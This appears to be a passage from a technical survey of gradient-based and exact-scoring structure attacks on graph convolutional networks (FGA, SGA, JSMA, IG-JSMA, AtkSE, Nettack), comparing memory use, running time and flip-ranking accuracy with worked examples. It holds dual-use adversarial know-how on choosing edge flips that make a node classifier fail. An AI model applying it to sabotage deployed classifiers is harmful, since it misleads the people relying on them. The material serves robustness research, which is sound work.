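Published memory figures for these attacks don't all measure the same thing. Li and colleagues list 1,483 MB for GradArgmax on PubMed, exactly the size of one dense matrix. Ngo and colleagues list 329 MB of graphics memory for FGA on PubMed and 331 MB on Cora. Their PubMed figure can't include a dense matrix for that dataset, because one wouldn't fit into 329 MB.

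If the software stores A as a list of its edges to save space, the loss has derivatives only for the edges on the list, and the attacker can only remove edges. Li and colleagues describe this limit in the sparse version of GradArgmax. They gave each attack a budget equal to the target's degree, so in a direct attack the sparse version would have removed all of the target's edges. They considered that unfair and used the dense version instead. Geisler and colleagues see no trivial way around the limit, because an attack has to represent an edge explicitly to get its derivative. Their own attack keeps a changing random sample of node pairs in memory.

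A targeted attack on a two-layer GCN can avoid most of this memory use, however. Flips with both ends more than two steps from the target can't affect it, so the attacker doesn't need to store their derivatives. A direct attack needs only the target's row and column, which take about 1.4 MB on OGB-arXiv. The attacker could list the target's missing edges explicitly with a weight of zero and leave out all other missing edges. FGA therefore fails on OGB-arXiv more because of how people usually implement it than because of what a direct attack requires.

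### The Simplified Gradient Attack

Li and colleagues built SGA around the same observation. They train the linearised GCN as a surrogate on the whole graph and then work on a small part of it:

1. Find the runner-up class, the wrong class to which the surrogate gives the target the highest probability.
2. Extract the subgraph of all nodes within two steps of the target and the edges between them.
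3. Compute the derivatives for links between the target and every node of the runner-up class, and keep as many of these nodes as the budget allows flips, choosing those with the largest derivatives.
4. Compute the structure score of every pair in the subgraph and of every link to a shortlisted node, and make the flip with the largest score.
5. If a new edge brings further nodes within two steps of the target, add them and their edges to the subgraph.
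6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget is used up.

For an influence attack, the target's neighbours take its place in the links to the runner-up class.

SGA normalises the subgraph with the degrees from the full graph, so the surrogate gives the target the same class scores as on the full graph. By Li and colleagues' formula, a direct attack on a typical Cora node evaluates only about 20 of the more than three million node pairs in the graph.

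SGA can miss candidates because it shortlists only nodes of one class and does so only once, using derivatives on the clean graph. In the worked example, a budget of one flip would leave only p on the shortlist, so the attack would never reconsider q.

SGA also counters vanishing gradients. The derivative of L_t for every edge contains the factor 1 − p_y, which is close to zero when the network is almost certain of its prediction, as trained networks often are. The factor is 0.27 in the worked example, but it would be 0.000045 with a margin of 10. Li and colleagues divide the class scores by 5 before softmax, which makes the model less certain. This reduces the margin of 10 to 2 and increases the derivatives of L_t about 500-fold.

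For a single target, though, the factor is the same for every edge, so it doesn't change which flip comes first. SGA replaces L_t with the log-probability of the runner-up class minus that of the true class, and the softmax normalization cancels out in this difference. In exact arithmetic, the scale factor only divides every derivative by 5.

Any benefit must therefore come from rounding. Li and colleagues also describe the problem as one of rounding, because a probability rounded to 0 has a logarithm of minus infinity and one rounded to 1 has a logarithm of zero. They name the scale factor as one possible reason SGA did better than GradArgmax, but their ablation varies only the radius of the subgraph, so it can't show whether the scale factor helps.

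### Running time

Li and colleagues report that a direct attack on one PubMed node took an average of 13.9 seconds with GradArgmax and 0.02 seconds with SGA, excluding the time to train the surrogate. On Reddit, the dense attack ran out of memory, while SGA took 12 seconds per node.

Ngo and colleagues found a different order on small graphs in 2026. Their times are for attacks on 50 targets:

| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | PubMed, 1 flip | PubMed, 5 flips |
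|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.36 s | 1.57 s | 13.7 s | 59.3 s |
| SGA | 16.9 s | 19.2 s | 18.1 s | 19.7 s |
| Nettack | 19.7 s | 62.8 s | 424 s | 1,754 s |

On Cora, with one flip per target, FGA was 47 times faster than SGA. A graphics card can compute a dense gradient for 2,708 nodes in a few milliseconds. SGA spent about a third of a second per target extracting the subgraph and about 3 milliseconds choosing the flip. FGA's time grows with the budget because it needs a new dense gradient after each flip. SGA extracts the subgraph once, so its time hardly grows, and on PubMed it was already faster than FGA with two flips per target. On OGB-arXiv, where FGA failed, SGA took about half a second per target.

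The two papers used different hardware and software, and Li and colleagues timed GradArgmax instead of FGA, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On graphs the size of Cora, the running time seems to depend more on the implementation than on the algorithm. SGA's shortcuts weaken the attack only slightly, at least at that size. With one flip per target in the evasion setting, SGA fooled Ngo and colleagues' GCN on 26% of the targets and FGA fooled it on 28%.

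## What do Jacobian saliency maps and integrated gradients add?

FGA, GradArgmax and SGA all rank edge flips by the derivative of a loss at the current graph. In 2019 Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives developed for other kinds of neural network. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA) differentiates the network's class outputs instead of a loss, and integrated gradients average a derivative along a path instead of taking it at one point. Replacing the loss with class outputs makes almost no difference in an edge attack on a single node. Averaging can matter more, because a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change and an edge flip is a much larger one.

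### The saliency map

JSMA was introduced in 2016 to make a network misclassify images by changing a few pixels. It starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input. In an edge attack on a target node t, the outputs are t's class probabilities and the inputs are the entries of the adjacency matrix A. The Jacobian therefore has one derivative, ∂p_c/∂A_ij, for each class c and each pair of nodes. Cora has seven classes, so its full Jacobian has seven times as many entries as a loss gradient.

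The attacker chooses a wrong class k and gives every absent edge a score:

S_ij = ∂p_k/∂A_ij × | Σ_{c≠k} ∂p_c/∂A_ij |

An edge's score is zero if strengthening the edge would lower the probability of class k or raise the combined probability of the other classes. To score the removal of an existing edge, the attacker reverses both conditions. On an image, the attacker changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until the predicted class changes.

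Class probabilities add up to 1, so the sum over the other classes in the formula equals −∂p_k/∂A_ij. The two conditions then become one, and the score is the square of ∂p_k/∂A_ij. The saliency map therefore ranks edges in the same order as the derivative of p_k alone.

The conditions are redundant with each other unless the attacker differentiates the raw scores before softmax, as the original attack on images did. Raw scores don't have a fixed sum, so the conditions can also reject good flips. The table gives invented derivatives of the raw scores for three possible new links, where y is the true class and o is a third class.

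| Link | Class k | Class y | Class o | Sum of y and o | Saliency | k minus y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.30 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 0 | +1.8 |

Link 1 is the only one with a positive saliency, but it does the least to close the gap between k and the true class. Link 2 fails because class o gains slightly more than y loses, and link 3 fails because k itself loses a little. The original attack scored pixels in pairs to avoid this problem, since one pixel can compensate for a small shortfall in the other.

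### Why JSMA and the loss gradient rank edges alike

The attacker often doesn't care which wrong class the target ends up in. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced a non-targeted form of JSMA for this case, and Wu and colleagues use a non-targeted form on graphs. Their attack lowers the probability of the class the network currently predicts. If the prediction is correct, that class is y, and the attacker needs only the derivatives of p_y.

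The loss in FGA is L_t = −ln(p_y), so by the chain rule

∂L_t/∂A_ij = −(1/p_y) × ∂p_y/∂A_ij

The factor −1/p_y is the same for every edge, so it scales all the derivatives equally and reverses their signs. The ranking stays the same because the attacker wants to raise the loss and lower the probability. In the worked example of the last section, the margin of 1 gives p_y = 0.731. Linking t to p has a probability derivative of −0.268 and a loss derivative of 0.367, and linking t to q has −0.252 and 0.345. Both methods rank p first.

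Wu and colleagues nevertheless list JSMA and the loss gradient, which they call FGSM, as separate attacks. In their comparison of four attacks, the small differences between these two probably come from retraining the victim model or from details of the code.

The rankings can differ when the attacker wants one particular class k, because with three or more classes the flip that most raises p_k may not be the one that most lowers p_y. They can also differ once the target is misclassified. The predicted class is then a wrong one, so if the attacker recomputes the derivatives for that class, lowering its probability could push the node back towards the correct class. FGA avoids this because its loss always uses the true class.

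With several target nodes, the factor 1/p_y gives a node with p_y = 0.9 a weight of 1.1 and a node with p_y = 0.05 a weight of 20. An attack on the summed loss therefore favours flips that affect nodes that are already misclassified. An attack on the summed probabilities does not apply these weights.

### A whole step instead of a tiny one

JSMA has the same weakness as the loss gradient, because both take the derivative at the current graph and extrapolate to a whole flip. This went wrong in the worked example, where the derivative ranked the link to p above the link to q and extrapolation put the margin below zero for both. The table compares these estimates with the exact results, which come from putting the whole edge into the margin formula. It also includes the two weaker flips from the last section, linking t to the well-connected paper h and removing one of t's old neighbours.

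| Flip | Change estimated from the derivative | True change | Margin after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add t–p | −1.365 | −0.981 | +0.019 |
| Add t–q | −1.284 | −1.039 | −0.039 |
| Add t–h | −0.111 | −0.078 | +0.922 |
| Remove an old neighbour | −0.056 | −0.092 | +0.908 |

An attacker who can flip only one edge and chooses it by the derivative adds the link to p and fails, because the model still narrowly classifies t correctly. Adding the link to q would have worked. The derivative also ranks the two weaker flips in the wrong order, since removing the neighbour does more damage than adding the link to h.

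The estimate for p is too optimistic because p has so few neighbours. At the current degrees, the link to p would have a weight of 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.408. But adding the link raises t's degree to 4 and p's degree to 3, which reduces the weight by 29%, to 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.289. The weight of the link to q falls by only 18%, from 0.204 to 0.167, because one more neighbour matters less to a node that already has many. In this example, the derivative overrates links to papers with few neighbours.

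Extrapolating from the derivative can even get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose another paper has degree 27 and a feature score of 1.9, which is fairly strong evidence for the true class. The derivative of the margin is −0.011, so adding the link looks useful to the attacker, but it raises the margin by 0.007. The error is small because the derivative is close to zero. In a model this simple, wrong signs occur among flips that hardly matter, but the ranking can be wrong even among the highest-ranked flips.

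Image attacks suffer less from this because the attacker can take smaller steps. By Taylor's theorem, a step of size δ changes the loss by the derivative times δ, plus a curvature term that grows with δ². Reducing δ from 1 to 0.01 makes the first term 100 times smaller and the curvature term 10,000 times smaller, so the derivative predicts the change in loss well. An edge flip always has δ = ±1. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that, because of this fixed step size, a flip chosen by gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective.

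In their 2018 paper, Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for several entries of A. The gradient often approximated the change poorly, and in two panels it had the opposite sign. They blamed this for the gradient attack they tested performing worse than Nettack, which uses exact changes. These few plots show that the problem exists in trained networks, but not how common it is.

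Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the misleading gradients and interacting pairs of flips in a search on Cora-ML, sampling pairs of flips that touched the same node. They found several cases of both problems for each node, and both occurred with two different loss functions. They don't report what share of the sampled flips had these problems, or whether the errors affected flips near the top of the ranking, where an attacker would notice them.

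### Averaging the derivative along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain predictions, for example by showing which pixels led a network to label an image as it did. They compare the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and average the gradient over all the points on the straight line between the two:

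IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, IG_i is the share of the output credited to input i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over discrete steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues say usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

One of their examples is the single-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. The integrated gradient also covers the rising part, so it gives x the full credit of 1.

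The method also satisfies completeness, meaning that the credits of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). If only one input differs between x and the baseline x′, its integrated gradient is therefore exactly the change in the output.

An edge flip is one such case. If the attacker raises the weight a of one new edge from 0 to 1 and keeps the rest of the graph fixed, the average derivative along that path equals the true change. The table shows the derivative of the margin along the path for the links to p and q.

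| Weight a of the new edge | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to p | −1.365 | −1.173 | −1.019 | −0.895 | −0.793 | −0.707 | −0.981 |
| Link to q | −1.284 | −1.170 | −1.071 | −0.986 | −0.911 | −0.845 | −1.039 |

The link to p starts with the larger derivative, but its derivative shrinks faster and becomes smaller than that of the link to q soon after a = 0.2. The averages equal the true changes in the previous table, so an attacker who ranked links by them would choose the link to q.

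This exactness isn't very useful by itself, because subtracting the margin without the edge from the margin with it gives the same exact change, using one extra run of the model and no gradients. In a direct attack on a Cora node, integrating over each edge's own path in 20 steps would take 54,140 gradient calculations, while running the model once per candidate edge takes 2,707 runs. Integrated gradients can save work only if one path covers many edges at once.

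### IG-JSMA

Wu and colleagues get this saving by moving the whole adjacency matrix. Their attack, IG-JSMA, works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the original graph and note the class c it predicts for the target.
2. For existing edges, use a baseline in which A is all zeros, and average the derivatives of p_c along the path between that baseline and the current graph.
3. For absent edges, do the same with a baseline in which A is all ones.
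4. Score the possible changes to node features in the same way.
5. Sort the edges and the features by score, and flip the best remaining candidate from either list until the budget runs out.

To lower p_c, the attacker removes edges with large positive averages and adds edges with large negative ones. (Step 5 of the pseudocode has the comparison reversed, so as printed it flips a feature when the best edge has the higher score.) Wu and colleagues also define IG-FGSM, which averages the derivatives of the loss instead. Because the factor 1/p_y varies along the shared path, IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA can rank edges differently even for a single target.

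They used 20 steps in one illustration and recommend more for targets with a low classification margin, adding steps until the performance stabilizes. Because all the edges share a path, 20 steps take 20 gradient matrices for removals and 20 for additions, regardless of the budget. FGA computes one matrix per flip, so it needs fewer when the budget is below 40 flips.

When the edges share a path, their scores are no longer exact. By completeness, the scores of all the existing edges add up to the difference between p_c on the real graph and p_c on a graph without any edges. Each score is an edge's share of that total, which can be far from the effect of removing that edge alone. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that economists use the same calculation to divide the cost of a project among its participants. They give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with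 a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the whole output of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second, but setting the second input alone to 0 would also reduce the output from 1 to 0.

The all-one baseline is even stranger, because it has every paper citing every other paper. A typical Cora node with four neighbours has a degree of 5, counting its self-loop. After the first of 20 steps towards the all-one matrix, each of its 2,703 absent edges has a weight of 0.05, which raises its degree to about 140. By the last step its degree is 2,708. Almost all the derivatives in the average therefore come from graphs in which the target's representation mixes information from the entire collection. They may still rank the candidate edges usefully, since a link to a node with strong evidence for a wrong class tends to hurt the target's classification in any graph,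 but this isn't guaranteed.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object more generally that integrated gradients assume continuous data, whereas graphs are discrete. Their graph-based version was better than the ordinary one at highlighting the features that matter for node classification on three real graphs. The objection is strong when the path changes the whole matrix, because the result then depends on graphs that can't exist. It is much weaker when the path changes only one edge, because the result depends only on the two real graphs at the ends.

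Papers may not all mean the same attack by this name. In their text, Wu and colleagues set the whole matrix to zeros or ones, but their printed formula scales a single entry and, for additions, leaves out the current graph. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), which tests the attack beside Nettack, FGA and SGA, describes it as varying one entry between 0 and 1. That version would be exact for each edge, apart from the error of using a limited number of steps, but very slow.

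Averaging gradients should help less with attacks on node features. In the linearised GCN, the scores are Â²XW, which is linear in the features X. Zügner and colleagues use this in Nettack to compute the exact effect of each feature change from the gradient. In the real network, only the ReLU can make the scores nonlinear in the features. Edge changes are harder to score because each one alters Â through both the link itself and the node degrees, and the model then multiplies by Â twice.

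Researchers still use the integrated-gradient attack as a baseline for feature changes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) compares it and Nettack with the paper's own feature attack, which uses node degrees and the model's weights but no gradients. The paper's attack did better in all 20 comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer. These results are weak evidence about how integrated gradients perform on edges.

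### JSMA against IG-JSMA

To test what the averaging adds, Wu and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in each of three graphs, once with ordinary JSMA and once with IG-JSMA, and retrained the GCN on the changed graph. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Graph | JSMA | IG-JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4% | 0% |
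| CiteSeer | 6% | 1% |
| PolBlogs | 4% | 1% |

(They call the first graph Cora-ML in their description of the data, but its 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges are those of Cora.)

IG-JSMA was better on all three graphs, but JSMA left very little room for improvement. With 100 nodes per graph, a gap as large as any one of these would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The combined results are more convincing, because 14 of 300 targets survived JSMA and only 2 survived IG-JSMA, which is unlikely to be chance. The budget for the test isn't stated. If it was large, as these success rates suggest, the test can't show how much the better ranking would help an attacker who has only one or two flips, which is when choosing p over q does the most harm.

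Wu and colleagues also checked the scores directly. With the GCN's weights fixed, they removed each edge within two steps of one target node in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. Most edges did not matter. The ordinary gradient gave almost every edge some importance and underestimated the importance of nodes, while integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the measured changes.

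This check is encouraging, but it covers only one node and relies on a comparison by eye. It also tests only edge removals, which ordinary gradients already handle well, as GradArgmax did in the edge-removal experiment by Dai and colleagues. It doesn't test additions, which attacks tend to favour and for which IG-JSMA needs the all-one baseline.

There is little newer evidence that IG-JSMA improves on JSMA for edge flips, so the claim still rests largely on the 2019 results. Ngo and colleagues chose the attacks for their 2026 benchmark partly by citation count and included neither method.

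### Correcting only the best candidates

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, return to the exact version, with each edge on its own path, and make it affordable by applying it to very few edges. They criticise the 2019 attack for having to score every pair of nodes with several gradient calculations, which they say limits it to evasion attacks on small graphs. Their own attack, AtkSE, is a global poisoning attack. For each flip it

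1. trains a surrogate model on the current graph
2. computes the gradient of the attack loss and discards the impossible flips
3. keeps the 64 remaining pairs with the largest derivatives
4. averages the derivative of each of these pairs at edge weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1
5. makes the flip with the best average.

If p and q were on the shortlist, step 4 would give −0.917 and −0.996. These are smaller in magnitude than the true changes of −0.981 and −1.039, because the five points leave out the start of the path, where the derivatives are largest. The order is still right, so the attacker chooses q. A pair whose derivative has the wrong sign at the start never reaches step 4, so AtkSE can't select it. Missing such pairs probably matters little if most of them are weak, as in the worked example.

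AtkSE moves 16 candidates along their paths at the same time, on the assumption that flips picked from so many pairs will rarely touch the same node. The 64 candidates need 20 gradient calculations, five for each of four batches. Checking the candidates exactly would take 64 runs of the surrogate without gradients. A gradient calculation usually takes a few times as long as a run of the model, so the time saved over trying all 64 flips looks small and may be zero.

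Liu and colleagues tested this step by removing it, so the attack went back to choosing the largest derivative. The table shows a GCN's average accuracy over ten runs after the attacker changed 5% of the edges.

| Graph | Clean | AtkSE without the path average | Full AtkSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
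| PolBlogs | 95.4% | 72.4% | 71.5% |

Correcting the gradient lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, which is 4% to 15% more damage than the uncorrected attack did. When the victim was GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, the correction's effect on the attack ranged from a gain of 2.0 points on PolBlogs to a loss of 0.2 on Cora-ML. So the plain gradient accounted for most of the damage, even though it poorly describes the effect of a whole flip. This is a global attack with hundreds of flips, so occasionally choosing the second-best edge reduces the damage only slightly.

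The gradient also has errors that integrating along a path cannot remove. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times from different random starting weights and recorded the derivatives for two edges of the same graph. One averaged about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, and flipping the first did more damage. But the two sets of values overlapped, so an attacker who trains only one surrogate may rank the edges in the wrong order. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the CiteSeer node features, too little to affect the classification, also made the derivative of an example edge fluctuate.

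AtkSE addresses the first problem by adding 80% of the previous step's accumulated gradient to each new gradient, and the second by averaging the gradient over five noisy copies of the features. Liu and colleagues removed each correction separately and judged that carrying over earlier gradients mattered most, ahead of the path average.

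## What does an attack gain by rescoring after every flip?

The score of an edge flip holds only for the graph on which the attacker computed it. Each flip changes the degrees of two nodes and therefore the weight of every edge at those nodes, so the scores of other flips nearby go out of date. An attacker with a budget of several flips can rank the candidates once and make the top ones, or rescore them after every flip. Rescoring takes longer, but it lets the attacker avoid flips that earlier ones have made useless or even harmful to the attack.

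### How one flip changes the value of the others

The one-layer example from the earlier sections shows how large the effect can be. The target t has two neighbours of its own class and a margin of 1. The attacker can link t to p or q, whose features point to another class, or to h, a well-connected paper of t's own class. He can also remove the link between t and one of its original neighbours. The table gives the exact change in the margin from each flip, both on the original graph and after other flips.

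| Flip | Original graph | After adding q | After adding p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add p | −0.981 | −0.742 | |
| Remove an old neighbour | −0.092 | −0.295 | −0.355 |
| Add h | −0.078 | +0.065 | +0.129 |

On the original graph, every term in t's sum supports the true class, so adding a link to h helps the attacker by diluting that sum. Once q is in the sum, dilution also weakens q's evidence, and h's own support for the true class outweighs the remaining benefit. Removing an old neighbour becomes three times as valuable, because it takes away evidence for the true class and gives q more weight.

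Suppose the attacker has three flips and ranks the candidates once by their derivatives. He adds p, q and h, and the margin ends at −0.652, which is worse for him than the −0.782 he had after two flips. If he had recomputed the derivatives after each flip, he would have seen that adding the link to h would by then raise the margin, and he would have removed an old neighbour instead, reaching −1.136. The model misclassifies t in all three cases, but on a target with a higher starting margin, a wasted third flip could decide whether the attack succeeds.

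A two-layer GCN classifies a paper using nodes up to two links away, so linking t to a remote paper v also brings v's neighbors into the calculation. Flips that join v to other papers can then affect the prediction for t, although they scored zero on the original graph. An attack that ranks flips only once leaves them at the bottom of its list.

### Attacks that rank once

The integrated-gradient attack IG-JSMA sorts its candidates once and works down the list. Wu and colleagues argue that integrated gradients make choosing edges much more efficient than iterative methods do. In theory they save work when the budget is large, but in practice the saving depends on the code. When Mafi and colleagues timed attacks on Cora in 2026, the integrated-gradient attack took about 154 seconds per target, while Nettack, which rescores after every change, took about 0.37 seconds. They compared changes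 to node features, and the slow attack probably integrated along a separate path for each candidate.

An attack can also flip several edges between rescorings. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) describes an attack that retrains its model after each flip, so 100 flips need 100 training runs. The paper notes that flipping several edges per run would save time "at the price of attack performance". *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) also describes an attack that flips the edge with the largest gradient and then recomputes, along with a faster variant that uses "a more aggressive edge flip".

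An attack that scores and sorts its candidate flips once can still beat one that rescores after every flip. Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per graph and retrained the GCN. IG-JSMA, which sorts once, left an average margin of −0.897 on Cora and −0.876 on CiteSeer, against −0.839 and −0.787 for Nettack, which rescores. But IG-JSMA also scores flips with the GCN itself, while Nettack uses a linear surrogate and has to respect a limit on degree changes. Both attacks made the GCN misclassify nearly every target, so the margins mainly show how far past the decision boundary they pushed the nodes.

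### Two attacks called FGA

An attack's name doesn't always show whether it rescores. In the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) that Chen and colleagues published in 2018, each iteration computes a new gradient matrix from the changed graph and makes one flip. Mujkanovic and colleagues use the name FGA for a single-step attack that flips all the highest-ranked edges at once, and they recommend it for quick prototypes because it computes only one gradient. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) again describes FGA as flipping one edge at a time.

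The term "greedy" also doesn't make clear whether an attack rescores after every flip. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* gives every possible link a noise value, an estimate of how much the link would disturb the target's sum. Its "noise-based greedy attack" adds the links with the highest values all at once, without rescoring, and the paper acknowledges that this may not be the best attack.

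| Attack | Described by | Score | Rescores after each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Chen and colleagues | Gradient | Yes |
| FGA, single-step | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Gradient | No |
| GradArgmax | Dai and colleagues | Gradient | Unclear |
| SGA | Li and colleagues | Gradient on a subgraph | Yes |
| IG-JSMA | Wu and colleagues | Gradient averaged along a path | No |
| Noise-based greedy attack | *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* | Noise value | No |
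| Nettack | Zügner and colleagues | Exact margin on a surrogate | Yes |
| Greedy Brute Force | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Exact loss on the victim | Yes |

None of these papers appears to compare using one gradient for the whole budget with computing a new one after every flip, for the same attack, model and targets. Li and colleagues recompute the gradient to better capture the actual change in the surrogate's loss, which is a sound reason, but they don't measure the benefit. The worked example shows that the benefit can be large for one node, but it is still unknown how many more targeted attacks would succeed with rescoring.

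### Nettack

Nettack rescores after every flip and replaces the gradient with an exact calculation on the linearised GCN, which the attacker trains once on the clean graph. The score of a flip is the surrogate loss L after the flip, which is the negative of the target's margin. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. List every pair of nodes with at least one end among the attacker nodes, which for a direct attack means the target alone.
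2. Discard the pairs whose flip would change the graph's degree distribution too much.
3. Compute L for each remaining flip.
4. If the attacker may also change node features, compute L for each allowed feature change.
5. Make the change with the highest score.
6. Go back to step 1 with the changed graph, until the budget runs out.

Because L always uses the strongest wrong class, Nettack can switch wrong classes between flips, whereas SGA picks one at the start and keeps it.

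### Updating one row of the squared matrix

Step 3 would be slow if the attacker had to recompute Â² for every candidate. He needs only t's row, and each entry of that row has a simple form. For a node v other than t,

[Â²]_tv = 1/√(d_t · d_v) × ( a_tv/d_t + a_tv/d_v + Σ_k a_tk·a_kv/d_k )

Here a_tv is 1 if t and v share an edge and 0 otherwise, and the degrees d count the self-loops. The two terms with a_tv come from the direct edge, and the sum runs over the common neighbours k of t and v. A flip between nodes m and n changes only their degrees and the terms that involve them. Zügner and colleagues therefore update an entry by undoing its old scaling, replacing the changed terms and applying the new scaling. This takes a small, fixed number of steps regardless of the graph's size.

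For example, suppose t and its neighbour u each have degree 3 and share no neighbours. The entry for u is 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3), or 0.222. If the attacker links t to a paper that has no edge to u, t's degree becomes 4, and the attacker can update the entry without looking at the rest of the graph. Undoing the scaling gives 2/3, replacing the term 1/3 with 1/4 gives 7/12, and dividing by √12 gives 0.168.

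### The degree test

In many real networks, a few nodes have very many links and most have few. The degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the changed graph and for the two sets of degrees combined. It then compares the fit of two separate power laws with the fit of a common one:

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the separate fits) − 2 × (log-likelihood of the common fit)

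Λ is close to zero when the two graphs have almost the same degrees, and Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below 0.004. For large samples from one power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test at the 5% level would object only above 3.84, a threshold nearly a thousand times higher. (The printed formula for the log-likelihood adds a multiple of the summed log-degrees, where a falling power law requires a subtraction, so this reading assumes a misprint.)

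Nettack always compares the changed graph with the original one, so small changes add up. A flip that passes the degree test at the start may fail it after three others, so the list of candidates, like the scores, can become outdated. Because each flip changes only two degrees, Nettack can also update Λ in constant time by keeping a running sum of the log-degrees.

Zügner and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded under the degree distribution test, and that without the test the distribution drifted further and further from the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues drop the test and limit only the number of flips. The test does little to keep a single node from looking suspicious, because it is based on the degrees of the whole graph. An attacker can also replace one of a paper's references with an unrelated one without changing that paper's degree.

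### What exact scoring costs

The running time of Nettack grows in proportion to

Δ × |𝒜| × (N × T + D)

where Δ is the budget, |𝒜| the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, T the number of nodes within two steps of the target and D the number of features. If 30 nodes lie within two steps of a Cora paper, a direct attack updates about 81,000 entries for each edge flip. An influence attack through five of the target's neighbours updates five times as many.

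In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, Nettack with a budget of five flips took 28 times as long on PubMed as on Cora, although PubMed has only about seven times as many nodes. Larger two-step neighbourhoods on PubMed could explain the rest of the increase. Chen and colleagues, who also found Nettack much slower than FGA, attribute the difference to selecting candidates by degree. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the degree test takes constant time per pair and the score update has to go through every node within two steps. Zügner and colleagues processed the candidates one after another when they timed the attack, and note that processing them in parallel would be easy.

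### How much exact scoring helps

In the p-and-q example, exact scoring chooses q, the only link that succeeds on its own. With two flips, an attacker using derivatives also adds both links, so the difference disappears. Exact scoring should therefore matter most when the budget is small compared with the number of good candidates.

A budget of one flip is also the cleanest setting for comparing the scores themselves, because no score is out of date yet. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, a single flip by Nettack fooled the GCN on 29.6% of the Cora targets, against 27.9% for FGA. On CiteSeer, the rates were 28.1% and 25.5%. After retraining, Nettack led by 3.5 points on Cora and 4.5 points on CiteSeer. Exact scoring did better in all four comparisons, but the results varied by 4 to 7 points, so each lead alone could be noise.

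The scores are also exact only for the surrogate, not the victim. Zügner and colleagues retrained a GCN after direct attacks and found that it misclassified almost every target, so they consider the surrogate a good enough approximation. Direct attacks still did significant damage when the attacker trained the surrogate on 10% of the graph, while influence attacks needed about 75%.

An attacker with full access to the victim model doesn't need a surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues' Greedy Brute Force attack tests candidate flips on the victim itself, makes the most damaging one, and repeats. To save time, it tests only flips that touch the target or one of its neighbours. For a Cora paper with four neighbours, that means running the model about 13,500 times for each flip it makes. Greedy Brute Force was the strongest of their evasion attacks on single targets, and Nettack and projected gradient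 descent rarely beat it. Nettack also searches greedily, so Greedy Brute Force's lead over it probably comes from scoring flips on the real model.

### Flips that work only together

A greedy attack evaluates flips one at a time, however exact its scores are. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give this as one reason for searching over whole sets of flips.

A small two-layer linear model shows the problem. Suppose t, its two neighbours and their other neighbours all have degree 3 and a feature score of +1, so t's margin is 1. The attacker controls only one remote paper, v, which has no links yet and also has a score of +1. Another remote paper, w, has one neighbour and a score of −6.

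| Flips by the attacker | Margin of t |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Link v to t | 1.149 |
| Link v to w | 1.000 |
| Link v to both t and w | 0.433 |
| The two flips a greedy attack makes | 0.959 |

Linking v to t alone brings another paper of t's own class into the sum and strengthens the correct prediction. Linking v to w alone has no effect on t, because w is still too far away. Together, the two links carry w's features to t in two steps. A greedy attacker never finds this pair, because the best first flip links v to a paper two steps from t, which slightly dilutes that paper's weight. The second flip causes another small dilution.

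This attacker can't link t to w directly, whereas one who controls t makes that link first and doesn't need v. Pairs of this kind are therefore likely to matter more in influence attacks, and in global attacks with hundreds of flips, than in a direct attack on one node. This fits the results of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who describe greedy attacks as relatively weak in general but found a greedy attack to be the best against single targets.

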